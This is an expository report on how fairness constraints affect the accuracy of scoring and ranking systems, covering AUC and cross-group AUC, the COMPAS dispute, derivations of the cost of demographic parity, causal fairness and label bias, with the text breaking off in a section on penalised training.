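# The accuracy cost of fairness constraints in ranking and scoring systems, and how it is measured

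## Scores, AUC and what it means for a ranking to be fair

A benefits office that suspects fraud in some of its 100,000 claims cannot examine them all. Such offices commonly use a statistical model to give each claim a number, sort the claims by that number and investigate those at the top. Banks rank loan applicants in much the same way, hospitals rank patients for preventive care, and cities rank sites for repair and inspection. The rule that produces the number is a *scoring function*. If it places one group of people higher than another without good reason, members of that group face more investigations that find nothing. The office may want to correct the scores, but the correction can make the list worse at finding fraud. Researchers disagree about how much worse, in large part because they measure the loss differently.

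### From a score to an AUC

A *positive* is a case that truly has the property the office is looking for, here fraud, and a *negative* is a case that does not. The share of positives in a group or population is its *base rate*. To turn scores into decisions, the office sets a threshold and investigates every claim that scores above it. The *true positive rate* is the share of positives above the threshold, and the *false positive rate* is the share of negatives above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. A score that is no better than chance gives a diagonal line, while a perfect score gives a curve through the top-left corner, where the office investigates every fraudulent claim and no honest ones.

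The area under the curve, or AUC, sums this up in one number, which is also the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, write it with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen positive, and S⁻ is the score of a randomly chosen negative. The AUC is the fraction of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with each tie counted as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

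AUC does not depend on the base rate, because every pair contains one positive and one negative, but the usefulness of the list does. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. If 2% of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent, the office opens 1,600 justified investigations and 9,800 unjustified ones. If 20% are fraudulent, the figures are 16,000 and 8,000, with the same ROC curve. AUC also gives weight to the whole list, although investigators see only the top of it, so some evaluations use partial AUC or precision at k instead.

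### Comparing groups pair by pair

Split the claimants into groups A and B, and the pairs fall into four kinds, depending on which group supplies the positive and which the negative. Write A⁺ for the score of a random positive from group A, B⁻ for that of a random negative from group B, and so on. Leaving ties aside, the fairness measures for scores are these:

- Within-group AUC, P(A⁺ > A⁻), which uses only pairs from one group.
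- One group's positives against everyone's negatives, P(A⁺ > S⁻).
- Everyone's positives against one group's negatives, P(S⁺ > A⁻).
- Cross-group AUC, or xAUC(A, B) = P(A⁺ > B⁻), with the positive from one group and the negative from the other.

A score is fair on a given measure if swapping groups A and B leaves the value unchanged. The choice of measure depends on how a high score affects a person. When a high score brings a loan, good borrowers who rank below bad ones have a grievance, so the comparison should start from each group's positives, the good borrowers. When a high score flags suspected fraud, honest claimants who rank above fraudsters have a grievance, so the comparison should start from each group's negatives, the honest claimants.

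Three teams published these measures in 2019, each for a different kind of system. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) examines whether models that score online comments for rudeness give high scores to comments simply because they contain words such as "gay" or "muslim". It compares comments that mention an identity with a "background" of all other comments. When there are only two groups, this comparison is the same as xAUC, though Vogel and colleagues use the whole population instead of the background.

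*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies a Google recommender system in which a positive is an item that the user clicks. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) credits it with the first pairwise fairness measure for rankings. The 2019 paper uses a six-item example to explain why pairs within a group and pairs across groups need separate treatment. If the system lists A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1, the clicked item outranks two of the other five. If the list is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1, the clicked item again outranks two of five, but every B item is below every A item although the user wanted a B. The difference shows when only cross-group pairs are counted, because A1 outranks two of the three B items in the first list and B1 outranks none of the A items in the second.

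Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, named xAUC and applied it to risk scores for courts, hospitals and lenders. They also proved that overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for the four kinds of pair. The weight on each kind is the share of all positives that come from the positive's group times the share of all negatives that come from the negative's group, so pairs involving a small group carry little weight. If group B accounts for a tenth of the positives and a tenth of the negatives, pairs inside group A carry 81% of the weight, each cross-group kind carries 9%, and pairs inside B carry 1%. If one of the xAUCs then dropped from 1 to 0.75, overall AUC would fall by just over 0.02.

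If every B score is slightly too high, but not by enough for any negative to outscore a positive, all of these measures stay at 1 and miss the shift. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the Average Equality Gap, which compares the group's positives with the background's. It is one half minus the chance that a random positive from the background outscores a random positive from the group. A value of zero means that neither side's positives tend to score higher than the other's. The same calculation works for negatives.

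### A ranking of eight claims

Group A has fraudulent claims scored 0.9 and 0.7 and honest ones scored 0.6 and 0.3. Group B has fraudulent claims scored 0.8 and 0.5 and honest ones scored 0.4 and 0.2. There are 16 ways to pair a fraudulent claim with an honest one, and the fraudulent claim has the higher score in 15 of them. The exception is the pair with B's fraudulent claim at 0.5 and A's honest claim at 0.6.

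| Measure | Original scores | After adding 0.15 to every B score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 15/16 | 1 |
| Within-group AUC, A | 1 | 1 |
| Within-group AUC, B | 1 | 1 |
| xAUC(A, B): A's positives, B's negatives | 1 | 1 |
| xAUC(B, A): B's positives, A's negatives | 3/4 | 1 |
| A's positives, everyone's negatives | 1 | 1 |
| B's positives, everyone's negatives | 7/8 | 1 |
| Everyone's positives, A's negatives | 7/8 | 1 |
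| Everyone's positives, B's negatives | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who computed only the within-group AUCs would find that both were perfect and miss the problem. To catch all the fraud, the office must set its threshold below 0.5, and it then investigates an honest claimant from A but no honest claimant from B.

Adding 0.15 to every B score removes the problem. B's fraudulent claims move to 0.95 and 0.65, and its honest ones to 0.55 and 0.35. The order within B stays the same because all four scores rise equally, but the claim at 0.65 is now above A's honest claim at 0.6. A threshold of 0.62 therefore separates every fraudulent claim from every honest one. The Average Equality Gap also falls to zero, because A's positives outscored B's in three of four comparisons before the shift and in two of four after it.

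A fairness repair can therefore raise AUC. The original score had in effect put the two groups on different scales, and that kind of mistake reduces both accuracy and fairness. Any shift between 0.1 and 0.3 works, but a shift of 0.35 raises B's honest claim from 0.4 to 0.75, above A's fraudulent claim at 0.7, and creates unfairness in the other direction. The repair also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Adding 0.15 to B's scores amounts to giving B a lower threshold, and Kallus and Zhou point out that a single threshold for everybody tends to be the rule where the law restricts different treatment by group.

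### Fairness at the threshold

The better-known fairness definitions concern decisions. *Demographic parity* requires the same selection rate in every group or, for a score with no fixed threshold, the same distribution of scores. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates. *Equalised odds* also requires equal false positive rates.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds partly because demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. Suppose 50 of 100 claims in group A are fraudulent and 20 of 100 in group B. A perfect detector selects 50 and 20, which violates demographic parity. To select 35 from each group, the office would have to leave 15 fraudulent claims in A uninvestigated and investigate 15 honest claimants in B. The perfect detector does satisfy equalised odds, with a true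 positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. Demographic parity must therefore lower AUC in a case like this one, however good the model.

Unequal base rates are the usual source of such conflicts. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) calls them a major complication in practice, and concludes that outside trivial cases nobody can maximise accuracy and fairness together, or satisfy every kind of fairness at once. The eight claims are a trivial case because the base rates are equal and a perfect score exists.

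A score satisfies equalised odds when it is statistically independent of group among positives and among negatives. Hardt and colleagues note that any threshold on such a score also satisfies equalised odds. Equal AUCs are a much weaker condition. In the eight claims after the repair, every AUC measure equals 1, yet a threshold of 0.68 catches both of A's fraudulent claims and only one of B's.

Vogel and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical bank's credit score. The score gives creditworthy people in both groups an equal chance of ranking above a bad borrower. But if the bank lends only to people who score above 0.85, it rejects 30% of the creditworthy people in one group and 60% in the other. Two continuous ROC curves that enclose equal areas must cross somewhere, so some threshold is fair, but nobody can choose which one. In this example it is 0.72, where the bank rejects 20%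 of good borrowers in each group and accepts about a quarter of the bad ones, perhaps more than it can afford. Vogel and colleagues propose constraining the curves at selected points, around the thresholds the bank might use. They expect that requiring equality at every threshold would often ruin the ranking.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 a choice between these definitions became a public dispute over COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It is made by Northpointe (now Equivant). ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. It treats a score of 5 or more as higher risk, and at that threshold the scores violate equalised odds by a wide margin. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants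 and 23% of white defendants were rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

Northpointe defended the score using within-group AUC, which it called "accuracy equity". ProPublica's own analysis supports the company on that measure, reporting a concordance (a close relative of AUC for events that happen at different times) of 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. ProPublica answered that the picture is very different for people the score wrongly marks as future criminals.

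Within-group AUC compares defendants of the same race, while xAUC compares Black defendants with white ones. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on COMPAS data for 6,167 people and found within-group AUCs of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. The gap was wider across groups. The model ranked a Black reoffender as riskier than a white non-reoffender in 81.3% of pairs, but ranked a white reoffender as riskier than a Black non-reoffender in only 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected from a random ranking.

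Those numbers describe a substitute model, because Kallus and Zhou wanted a finer scale than the ten COMPAS grades. ProPublica's published counts allow a rough check on COMPAS itself. If "low" and "higher" risk are treated as a two-value score and ties count as half, the chance of ordering a reoffender and a non-reoffender correctly is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, where TPR is the true positive rate for the reoffender's racial group and FPR is the false positive rate for the non-reoffender's. This gives 0.64 within each race. Across races, it gives 0.74 for Black reoffenders against white non-reoffenders and 0.54 for white reoffenders against Black non-reoffenders. The gap is about 0.21, as in the substitute model.

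A known error in the data probably does not affect this check, which uses only the false positive and false negative rates. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in constructing the dataset inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

It is harder to say whether the gap is a fault in the score. In ProPublica's counts, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, though both figures are presumably too high, given the error. A group with a higher base rate will tend to have higher scores, and Kallus and Zhou show that, for bell-shaped score distributions of equal spread, a difference in groups' average scores is enough to create an xAUC gap. They add that calling the gap unfair assumes that innocent people of either race should face similar risks of misranking,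 whatever the base rates. Someone who accepts that assumption has reason to close the gap even if the score is as accurate as the data allow. Doing so may lower AUC, though it did not in the eight claims.

### Repairs and their price

An office can intervene at three points. It can change the data, for instance by resampling so that each group makes up half of the training set. It can change the training by adding a constraint or a *fairness penalty*, a term that grows with the gap between groups. Or it can keep the model as it is and change the finished scores or thresholds, which is called *post-processing*. The shift of 0.15 was post-processing, and so is the method of Hardt and colleagues, which gives each group its own threshold and adds randomisation where equalised odds requires it.

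To put a price on any of these, let F be the set of scoring functions that the office is willing to consider, and let gap(f) be the difference between groups on its chosen fairness measure. The *AUC cost* of keeping the gap within a limit ε is

cost(ε) = [highest AUC of any f in F] − [highest AUC of any f in F with gap(f) ≤ ε]

In *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) train models to maximise AUC while keeping the differences between cross-group accuracies to at most ε. Repeating this for many values of ε gives the *fairness-accuracy frontier*, the set of models for which neither fairness nor accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. Vogel and colleagues instead use a penalty, maximising AUC − λ·gap. Raising λ from zero moves the best solution along the frontier towards greater fairness.

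Under this definition, the accuracy cost cannot be negative, because a constraint only removes candidate scores from F. The repair of the eight claims raised AUC by 1/16 because the original score was not the best in F. If F includes scores that treat the groups differently, the best unconstrained score has an AUC of 1, and the xAUC gap can be closed without lowering it. If the law rules such scores out, F is smaller and both terms of the formula may change. A before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effect of the fairness constraint with the shortcomings of the original model.

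Kallus and Zhou report such before-and-after comparisons, in which they applied an increasing function to one group's scores so that the two xAUCs nearly matched. An increasing function preserves the order within each group, so any change in overall AUC must come from cross-group pairs. On the Framingham heart-disease data, AUC went from 0.771 to 0.772. On the COMPAS data, the lower xAUC rose from about 0.60 to 0.72, the higher one fell from about 0.81 to 0.72, and overall AUC dropped from 0.743 to 0.730, or 13 more misordered pairs in every thousand. Their standard errors for within-group AUCs on these two datasets range from 0.011 to 0.018, so even the COMPAS loss is about as large as the noise in a single AUC estimate.

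## What theory and simulation say about the cost

Theoretical analysis can separate the effect of a fairness constraint on accuracy from the flaws of a particular model by calculating how much accuracy the best possible score would lose under that constraint.

### The best possible ranking

Let η(x) be the true probability that a case with features x is positive. No score based on the same features can have a higher AUC than η. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (Lukasik, Menon and colleagues, 2025) restates the underlying theorem that a score reaches the highest possible AUC only if it ranks every case above all cases with a lower η.

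To see why, suppose one claim has a 60% chance of being fraudulent and another has a 20% chance. AUC counts the pair only if one turns out to be fraudulent and the other honest. The probability that only the 60% claim is fraudulent is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that only the 20% claim is fraudulent is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Ranking the 60% claim higher is therefore right six times as often as it is wrong. The difference between these two probabilities, 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40, equals the difference between the claims' chances of being fraudulent, 0.6 − 0.2. This is true for any two chances p and q, because p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

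A constraint therefore does not lower AUC if sorting by η already satisfies it. Otherwise some pairs must tie or change places, and each change lowers AUC in proportion to the difference in η. Swapping a 51% claim with a 49% claim barely lowers AUC, while swapping a 90% claim with a 10% claim lowers it forty times as much.

A trained model, however, only approximates η. It learns from a limited sample, its form may be too simple, and it may pick up accidental patterns. If the resulting errors push one group too far down the list, a fairness constraint can move the scores closer to η and raise AUC, as the repair of the eight claims did. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, note, as earlier researchers had, that a constraint may also improve accuracy on new cases because it limits how closely the model can fit its training data.

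### The price of demographic parity

The derivation below, which is original to this report, shows how much accuracy the best score loses if its distribution must be the same in every group.

Only the order of the scores affects AUC, so replace each score with the person's percentile in the whole population, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, breaking ties at random. Let p be the base rate. A randomly chosen positive outscores, on average, half of the positives and a share of the negatives equal to the AUC. Hence

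average percentile of the positives = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC

and maximising AUC amounts to pushing the positives as high as possible on average. Under demographic parity, each group has to fill the percentiles evenly. The order inside group A then has no effect on the places open to group B, so the office can order each group separately, and the best order within a group is by η. The best score under exact demographic parity is therefore each person's percentile rank within their own group. The top 5% of A share the top of the list with the top 5% of B, and so on down.

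Suppose now that the office can tell fraudulent claims from honest ones perfectly in the earlier example, where group A has 50 frauds among its 100 claims and group B has 20 among its 100. Percentile ranking puts the frauds in the top 50 places of A and the top 20 places of B. Places 21 to 50 therefore mix 30 fraudulent claims from A with 30 honest claims from B. These form 900 pairs of one fraudulent and one honest claim, and half of them come out in the wrong order. There are 70 × 130 = 9,100 such pairs in all, so AUC falls from 1 to about 0.95.

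The same count works for any two groups of equal size with base rates a and b, where a is the larger. The mixed stretch contains a share (a − b)/(a + b) of all positives and a share (a − b)/(2 − a − b) of all negatives, and half of the pairs between them are wrong:

AUC loss of a perfect scorer = (a − b)² / [2(a + b)(2 − a − b)]

The loss depends on the square of the gap in base rates, so small gaps cause very little loss. For groups of unequal size, the same reasoning gives a loss of half the squared correlation between group membership and the target. With base rates of 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B, the loss is 0.095 if the groups are equally large but only 0.029 if B makes up a tenth of the population.

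The loss can be larger for an imperfect scorer than for a perfect one. Suppose the features reveal a person's group and nothing else useful. The best unconstrained score then ranks everyone in A above everyone in B, but under demographic parity the ranking is no better than random. The loss is 1/(a − b) times the perfect scorer's.

| Base rates, equal groups | Loss, perfect scorer | Loss, features that reveal only the group |
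|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.067 |

In ProPublica's data for Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the two groups were the same size, requiring them to have the same distribution of scores would lower the AUC of a perfect model by about 0.007 and that of a model based only on race by about 0.061. The same constraint can therefore have a negligible effect on an accurate model and a serious effect on a weak one.

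A perfect scorer already satisfies equalised odds and xAUC parity, whatever the base rates, so imposing either does not reduce its accuracy. This difference between the definitions accounts for part of the disagreement about whether fairness reduces accuracy. In their May 2024 technical report *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plecko and Bareinboim observe that papers reporting little or no trade-off often use equalised odds. They accept that the loss of accuracy under equalised odds may be negligible where predictions are good. Predictions on COMPAS are not good, and Kallus and Zhou lost 0.013 there by closing the xAUC gap.

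### The link between the target and the group

Under the formula, demographic parity greatly reduces accuracy when a person's group strongly predicts the target. *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018) establishes a similar dependence for yes-or-no decisions, without assuming a perfect predictor. An earlier version, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), gives the argument in detail.

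Their starting point is that demographic parity fails to the extent that somebody could guess a person's group from the decision. Accuracy then means predicting the target well, and fairness means predicting the group badly, so both become error rates. For a chosen balance between them, the most accurate rule selects a person when

η(x) − c − λ(g(x) − d) > 0

Here c is the threshold the office would use if it ignored fairness, g(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to the group at issue, d is a reference level for that probability, and λ is the weight on fairness. With c = d = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.58 for a person who is 90% likely to belong to the group and 0.42 for a person who is 10% likely to belong.

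If the office knows each person's group, g(x) is either 0 or 1 and the rule is one threshold per group, here 0.4 and 0.6. Alabdulmohsin (2020) proved in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* that the best fair rule has this form in a broader setting, possibly with a random choice for people exactly at the threshold. This supports post-processing, because an office can estimate η as well as it can and then adjust the thresholds. Selecting the top tenth of a percentile list also means applying a separate threshold to η in each group.

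Menon and Williamson then define a frontier F(τ) as the error of the best rule whose fairness is at least τ, minus the error of the best rule with no constraint. The frontier is zero up to the fairness of the unconstrained rule and never falls after that. If the office measures unfairness by the difference between selection rates, the frontier is also convex, so each equal step towards parity adds at least as much error as the one before. Menon and Williamson give no such guarantee for the ratio of selection rates, which US employment guidelines use.

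Unless the fair rule involves random choices, the cost has a simple form:

F(τ) = average of |η(x) − c| over the whole population, counting only people whose decision changes

People whose decisions stay the same add nothing to the accuracy cost. A changed decision adds very little if the person's η is close to the threshold, and a lot if their outcome is nearly certain.

Their worked example has a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The target is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to the group when x is above some number t. When t is near 0, group membership and the target almost coincide, so even a mild fairness constraint reduces accuracy. As t grows, they overlap less, and a stricter constraint can be met without losing accuracy. Beyond that point, the loss rises in a straight line as the constraint tightens, because each changed decision adds the same amount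 of error. If η, the probability that the target is positive, instead climbs smoothly with x, the loss follows a curve, because the rule can first change decisions for people whose probability is near 50%, where a change adds little error. In a problem of that kind, an office could close much of a gap with a small part of the accuracy loss needed to close all of it.

*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) also derives this dependence. It defines a "price of fairness" as the increase in prediction error that a constraint causes, and relates this increase to the alignment between the target and a variable describing the sensitive attribute.

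Menon and Williamson stress that the cost they measure is inherent to the problem, so a better algorithm cannot remove it, though better features can change it. They left finding the best fair score for AUC to future work. Four years after the first version of their paper, Vogel and colleagues still raised the question of an exact formula for fair scoring in their closing discussion.

### Many constraints, little guarantee

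Vogel and colleagues established which AUC constraints count as fairness constraints. An auditor can mix the four score distributions (positives and negatives in groups A and B) in any proportions, compute the AUC between two mixtures, and require it to equal the AUC between two others. Some of these constraints make no sense. For example, if the two groups had identical score distributions, requiring A's positives to outscore B's negatives exactly as often as they outscore B's positives would force the AUC to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

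A sensible constraint should hold automatically when the groups' positives have the same features, and their negatives do too. According to the theorem, the constraints that pass this test are exactly the weighted sums of five differences, set to zero. Leaving ties aside, the five are:

- P(B⁻ > A⁻) − ½, which compares the groups' negatives.
- ½ − P(B⁺ > A⁺), which compares their positives.
- P(A⁺ > A⁻) − P(B⁺ > A⁻), which sets both groups' positives against A's negatives.
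- P(B⁺ > A⁻) − P(A⁺ > B⁻), the gap between the two xAUCs.
- P(A⁺ > B⁻) − P(B⁺ > B⁻), which sets both groups' positives against B's negatives.

The last three differences add up to the gap between the within-group AUCs. All five differences are zero for a perfect score that takes only the values 1 and 0, with ties counted as half. Therefore, no constraint in the family reduces a perfect scorer's accuracy.

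These constraints reduce accuracy only slightly, partly because they are weak. As the credit example showed, two groups can have equal AUCs and very different rejection rates at the threshold a bank uses. Equal AUCs mean only that the difference between the two ROC curves averages zero over the whole range. If one curve is higher in some places, it must be lower in others, so continuous curves have to cross at least once, but equal AUCs guarantee nothing beyond that one crossing.

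Constraining the curves at chosen points buys a stronger guarantee. If the groups' curves agree to within ε at those points, then everywhere else they differ by at most

ε + [(B + b)/2b] × (largest distance between neighbouring points)

where b and B are the lowest and highest densities of the scores. If the density stays between 0.5 and 2, points spaced 0.02 apart add at most 0.05 to the gap. The bound requires scores without flat or very steep stretches, and it weakens quickly if the points are few.

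Vogel and colleagues, who train scores by the penalty method described earlier, also prove that the shortfall from the best penalised score shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. But their bound grows roughly as the inverse square of the share of the rarest combination of group and label. If positives from group B make up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the bound is about a hundred times larger. An office that detects little fraud in a small group may therefore be unable to tell whether a loss of accuracy comes from the constraint itself or from estimating it badly.

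### Rankings that no score can produce

All of these costs apply when the office scores each case and sorts by score. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) proved in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that, for some kinds of fairness, no score reaches the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They study systems that rank a new set of items for every query, such as the applicants for one job. They give relevant items more weight near the top of the list, and measure unfairness as the gap between the two groups' average position-weighted relevance within a single list.

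For example, suppose two items from A and two from B are equally relevant, and the position weights are 1, 0.5, 0.39 and 0.33. A score that depends only on relevance and group gives items in the same group the same value, so it produces either A, A, B, B or the reverse, with a gap of 0.39 between the groups' average weights. The order A, B, B, A is equally useful and has a gap of only 0.22. Giving all four items the same score and breaking ties at random still leaves an average gap of 0.30.

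Usefulness adds up item by item, but fairness depends on the make-up of the whole list, which a score for one item cannot take into account. Singh and colleagues prove that randomised scores have the same limitation. They also ran a simulation with eight items per query, few enough to try every possible order. The best fixed score and a trained randomised score gave nearly identical trade-offs between usefulness and fairness, and both fell clearly short of the optimum. A beam search, which builds each list from the top while keeping the four most promising partial lists, came much closer without learning about fairness in advance.

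A repeat of the comparison on COMPAS data used lists of ten defendants, with predicted risk grades because the true ones would not be available in practice. The beam search did at least as well as the trained score for most weightings of usefulness against fairness, and the methods' results converged when only usefulness counted.

Singh and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover fairness defined as a property of the score itself. Demographic parity of scores is such a property, so the percentile result still holds. But a city that wants every week's inspection list to be balanced between districts might lose less accuracy than a frontier based on scoring functions suggests.

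### The causal argument

Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that the trade-off is almost always present when fairness is defined causally. They distinguish three connections between group and outcome: a direct effect, an indirect effect through something like education, and an association due only to background factors such as age. A causally fair predictor blocks the connections that someone has judged unfair and leaves the others as strong as they are in the data.

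Their simplest case is an outcome Y = αX + γW + noise, where X marks the group and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and W is an intermediate variable that X influences. The best predictor is αX + γW. Blocking the direct effect of X leaves γW and increases the mean squared error by α²/2, or by α²/4 if the predictor may also include a constant. Either increase is zero only if the group has no direct effect. A perfect predictor reproduces every effect in the outcome, so it violates the constraint whenever the blocked effect exists. In this respect, causal fairness is closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds.

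On COMPAS data, Plecko and Bareinboim found that blocking the indirect effect of race, which runs through juvenile offences, earlier offences and the degree of the charge, reduced AUC by about 0.12 on average. Blocking the association through age and sex reduced it by about 0.06, and blocking the direct effect hardly reduced it at all. The total loss of about 0.18 is more than ten times the loss Kallus and Zhou found when they equalised the xAUCs on COMPAS data. Blocking the indirect effect narrowed the gap between the groups' average predictions by about five percentage points, and blocking the association narrowed it by about three.

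The figures depend on the order in which the connections are blocked, and one step raised AUC by 0.04, so the evidence supports no claim stronger than "almost always". The analysis also assumes no hidden common causes and, like everything above, treats the recorded outcome as correct.

### When the labels are biased

A label of "fraud" usually means that somebody investigated a claim and found fraud. If investigators look harder at one group, the records will overstate that group's share of the fraud, and a score that reproduces the records will look more accurate than it is.

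Suppose groups A and B have 200 claims each, half with strong warning signs and half with weak ones. In both groups, 60% of the strong-sign claims and 40% of the weak-sign claims are fraudulent. Investigators catch all of the fraud in A but only half of it in B, so B's recorded fraud rates are 30% and 20%. The best score for these records ranks A's strong-sign claims first, then A's weak-sign claims, then B's strong-sign claims, then B's weak-sign claims. Percentile ranking within groups puts the strong-sign claims from both groups first.

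| Labels used to measure AUC | Ranking by recorded rates | Percentile ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.673 | 0.580 |
| True | 0.550 | 0.600 |

Demographic parity lowers accuracy by 0.093 when measured on the recorded labels, but raises it by 0.05 on the true labels, because it moves B's strong-sign claims back above A's weak-sign ones. If the investigators had instead missed nothing and fraud really were half as common in B, the records would be identical and the loss of 0.093 would be real. The office cannot tell from the records alone which situation it is in.

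Wick and colleagues made this argument in 2019 and tested it by simulation, the only setting where researchers can be sure of the true labels. They generated data in which the true label was independent of the group, an assumption known as "we're all equal", and then corrupted the labels by an adjustable amount. They trained an ordinary classifier on the corrupted labels, along with three fair ones that aimed for equal selection rates. One used a penalty on the training data, another reweighted the training cases, and the third used a penalty on additional, unlabelled data. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, so the effect sizes do not translate into AUC.

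The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on the corrupted labels, as in most of the literature, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier on the true labels. This advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their result may look circular, since it assumes that the truth is fair and then finds that fairness helps. They reply that fairness does not guarantee accuracy even when the assumption holds, because a random classifier is also fair. Their simulation shows that ordinary training methods can achieve the possible gain in accuracy.

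A variant based on COMPAS shows how much the result depends on the assumption. Wick and colleagues treated the recorded reoffending as the truth and added label bias of their own. The groups' base rates differ in these data, so requiring equal selection rates imposes a false assumption. Fairness reduced accuracy when the added bias was small and improved it only when the bias was large enough. Nobody knows how large the bias is in real records. Wick and colleagues note that the COMPAS outcome covers only two years and treats every crime as if the police had caught the offender.

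They also simulated selection bias, in which the training sample is unrepresentative. With label bias fixed at 20%, they made positives from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data but not the test data. The ordinary classifier learned to disfavour the group, while the two fair classifiers that relied on the training data overcorrected and disfavoured everybody else. Both errors reduced accuracy, even on the corrupted labels. Only the classifier with the penalty on unlabelled data kept selection rates nearly equal, and it was more accurate than the ordinary one on both the true and the corrupted labels. This is the most useful finding for an office without true labels, because the office could compute accuracy on the corrupted labels and see the gain. The penalty does require unlabelled data that are free of the selection bias.

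A reviewer made that point in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), calling the assumption a critical limitation and objecting that the experiments used only synthetic data. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas but found its experimental validation lacking. *How to Be Fair?*, a later mathematical analysis, explains the results of Wick and colleagues by matching types of bias to the fairness measures that correct them. It also finds cases where minimising a fairness measure does not produce the fairest possible distribution. An office would therefore need to know both the type and the amount of its bias.

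Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, also argue that the usual measurements judge accuracy against the wrong standard. But they assume that the labels are correct and the bias is in the features, which are noisier for a disadvantaged group and make its positives and negatives harder to tell apart.

In one example, exam scores for qualified and unqualified candidates in each group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified candidates average 4 in both groups. Unqualified candidates average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these marks, 2.3% of qualified candidates in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity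 requires these rates to match. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 achieves that, but 16% of its unqualified candidates now pass, and the group's overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. Raising the privileged group's pass mark to 2.5 also works, but raises that group's overall error from 2.3% to 3.7%.

Dutta and colleagues then prove that there is always an "ideal" population in which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example, this is a population where the disadvantaged group's unqualified candidates average 0, as the other group's do. A pass mark of 2 is then the best choice for both groups, so there is no trade-off.

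The theorem is weaker evidence than it appears to be that fairness can come without a loss of accuracy. An ideal population exists whatever caused the gap, so its existence is not evidence that the exam is unfair. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that there is more than one such population, and suggest choosing the one closest to the observed data. Because the labels in this account are true, the extra unqualified candidates who pass really are unqualified. Plecko and Bareinboim list the paper among those whose conclusion they reject. The disagreement is partly due to Plecko and Bareinboim measuring accuracy in the population that exists, while Dutta and colleagues measure it in one that might have existed under fairer conditions.

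Another result in the same paper holds whichever of those populations is chosen. New features improve the separation of positives from negatives in a group if, and only if, they carry information about the target that the existing features lack. Adding a second test to the example, on which qualified candidates average one point more than unqualified ones, cuts the disadvantaged group's lowest possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%. Collecting more information burdens the people concerned, but Dutta and colleagues reply that applicants for a job or a loan generally want the chance to provide it, and that an institution can ask every group for the same information. That reply is less convincing for a fraud investigation, which few claimants would choose to undergo.

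## Experiments that penalise unfairness during training

A trained model only approximates the theoretically ideal scores, so making it fairer may reduce its accuracy more than fairness requires. Between 2020 and 2023, several teams measured this accuracy loss by adding a fairness penalty to training. They used linear models and ordinary neural networks on tables of personal data, so their results cover those methods but not today's largest models. Developers also use such penalties to train detectors of faked faces.

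### From the objective to a curve

The penalty method of Vogel and colleagues maximises AUC − λ × |gap|, where λ sets how much AUC can be given up for a given reduction in the gap. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an AUC of 0.78 and a gap of 0.02. The more accurate model has the higher penalised AUC when λ is below 0.25, and the fairer model does when λ is above 0.25.

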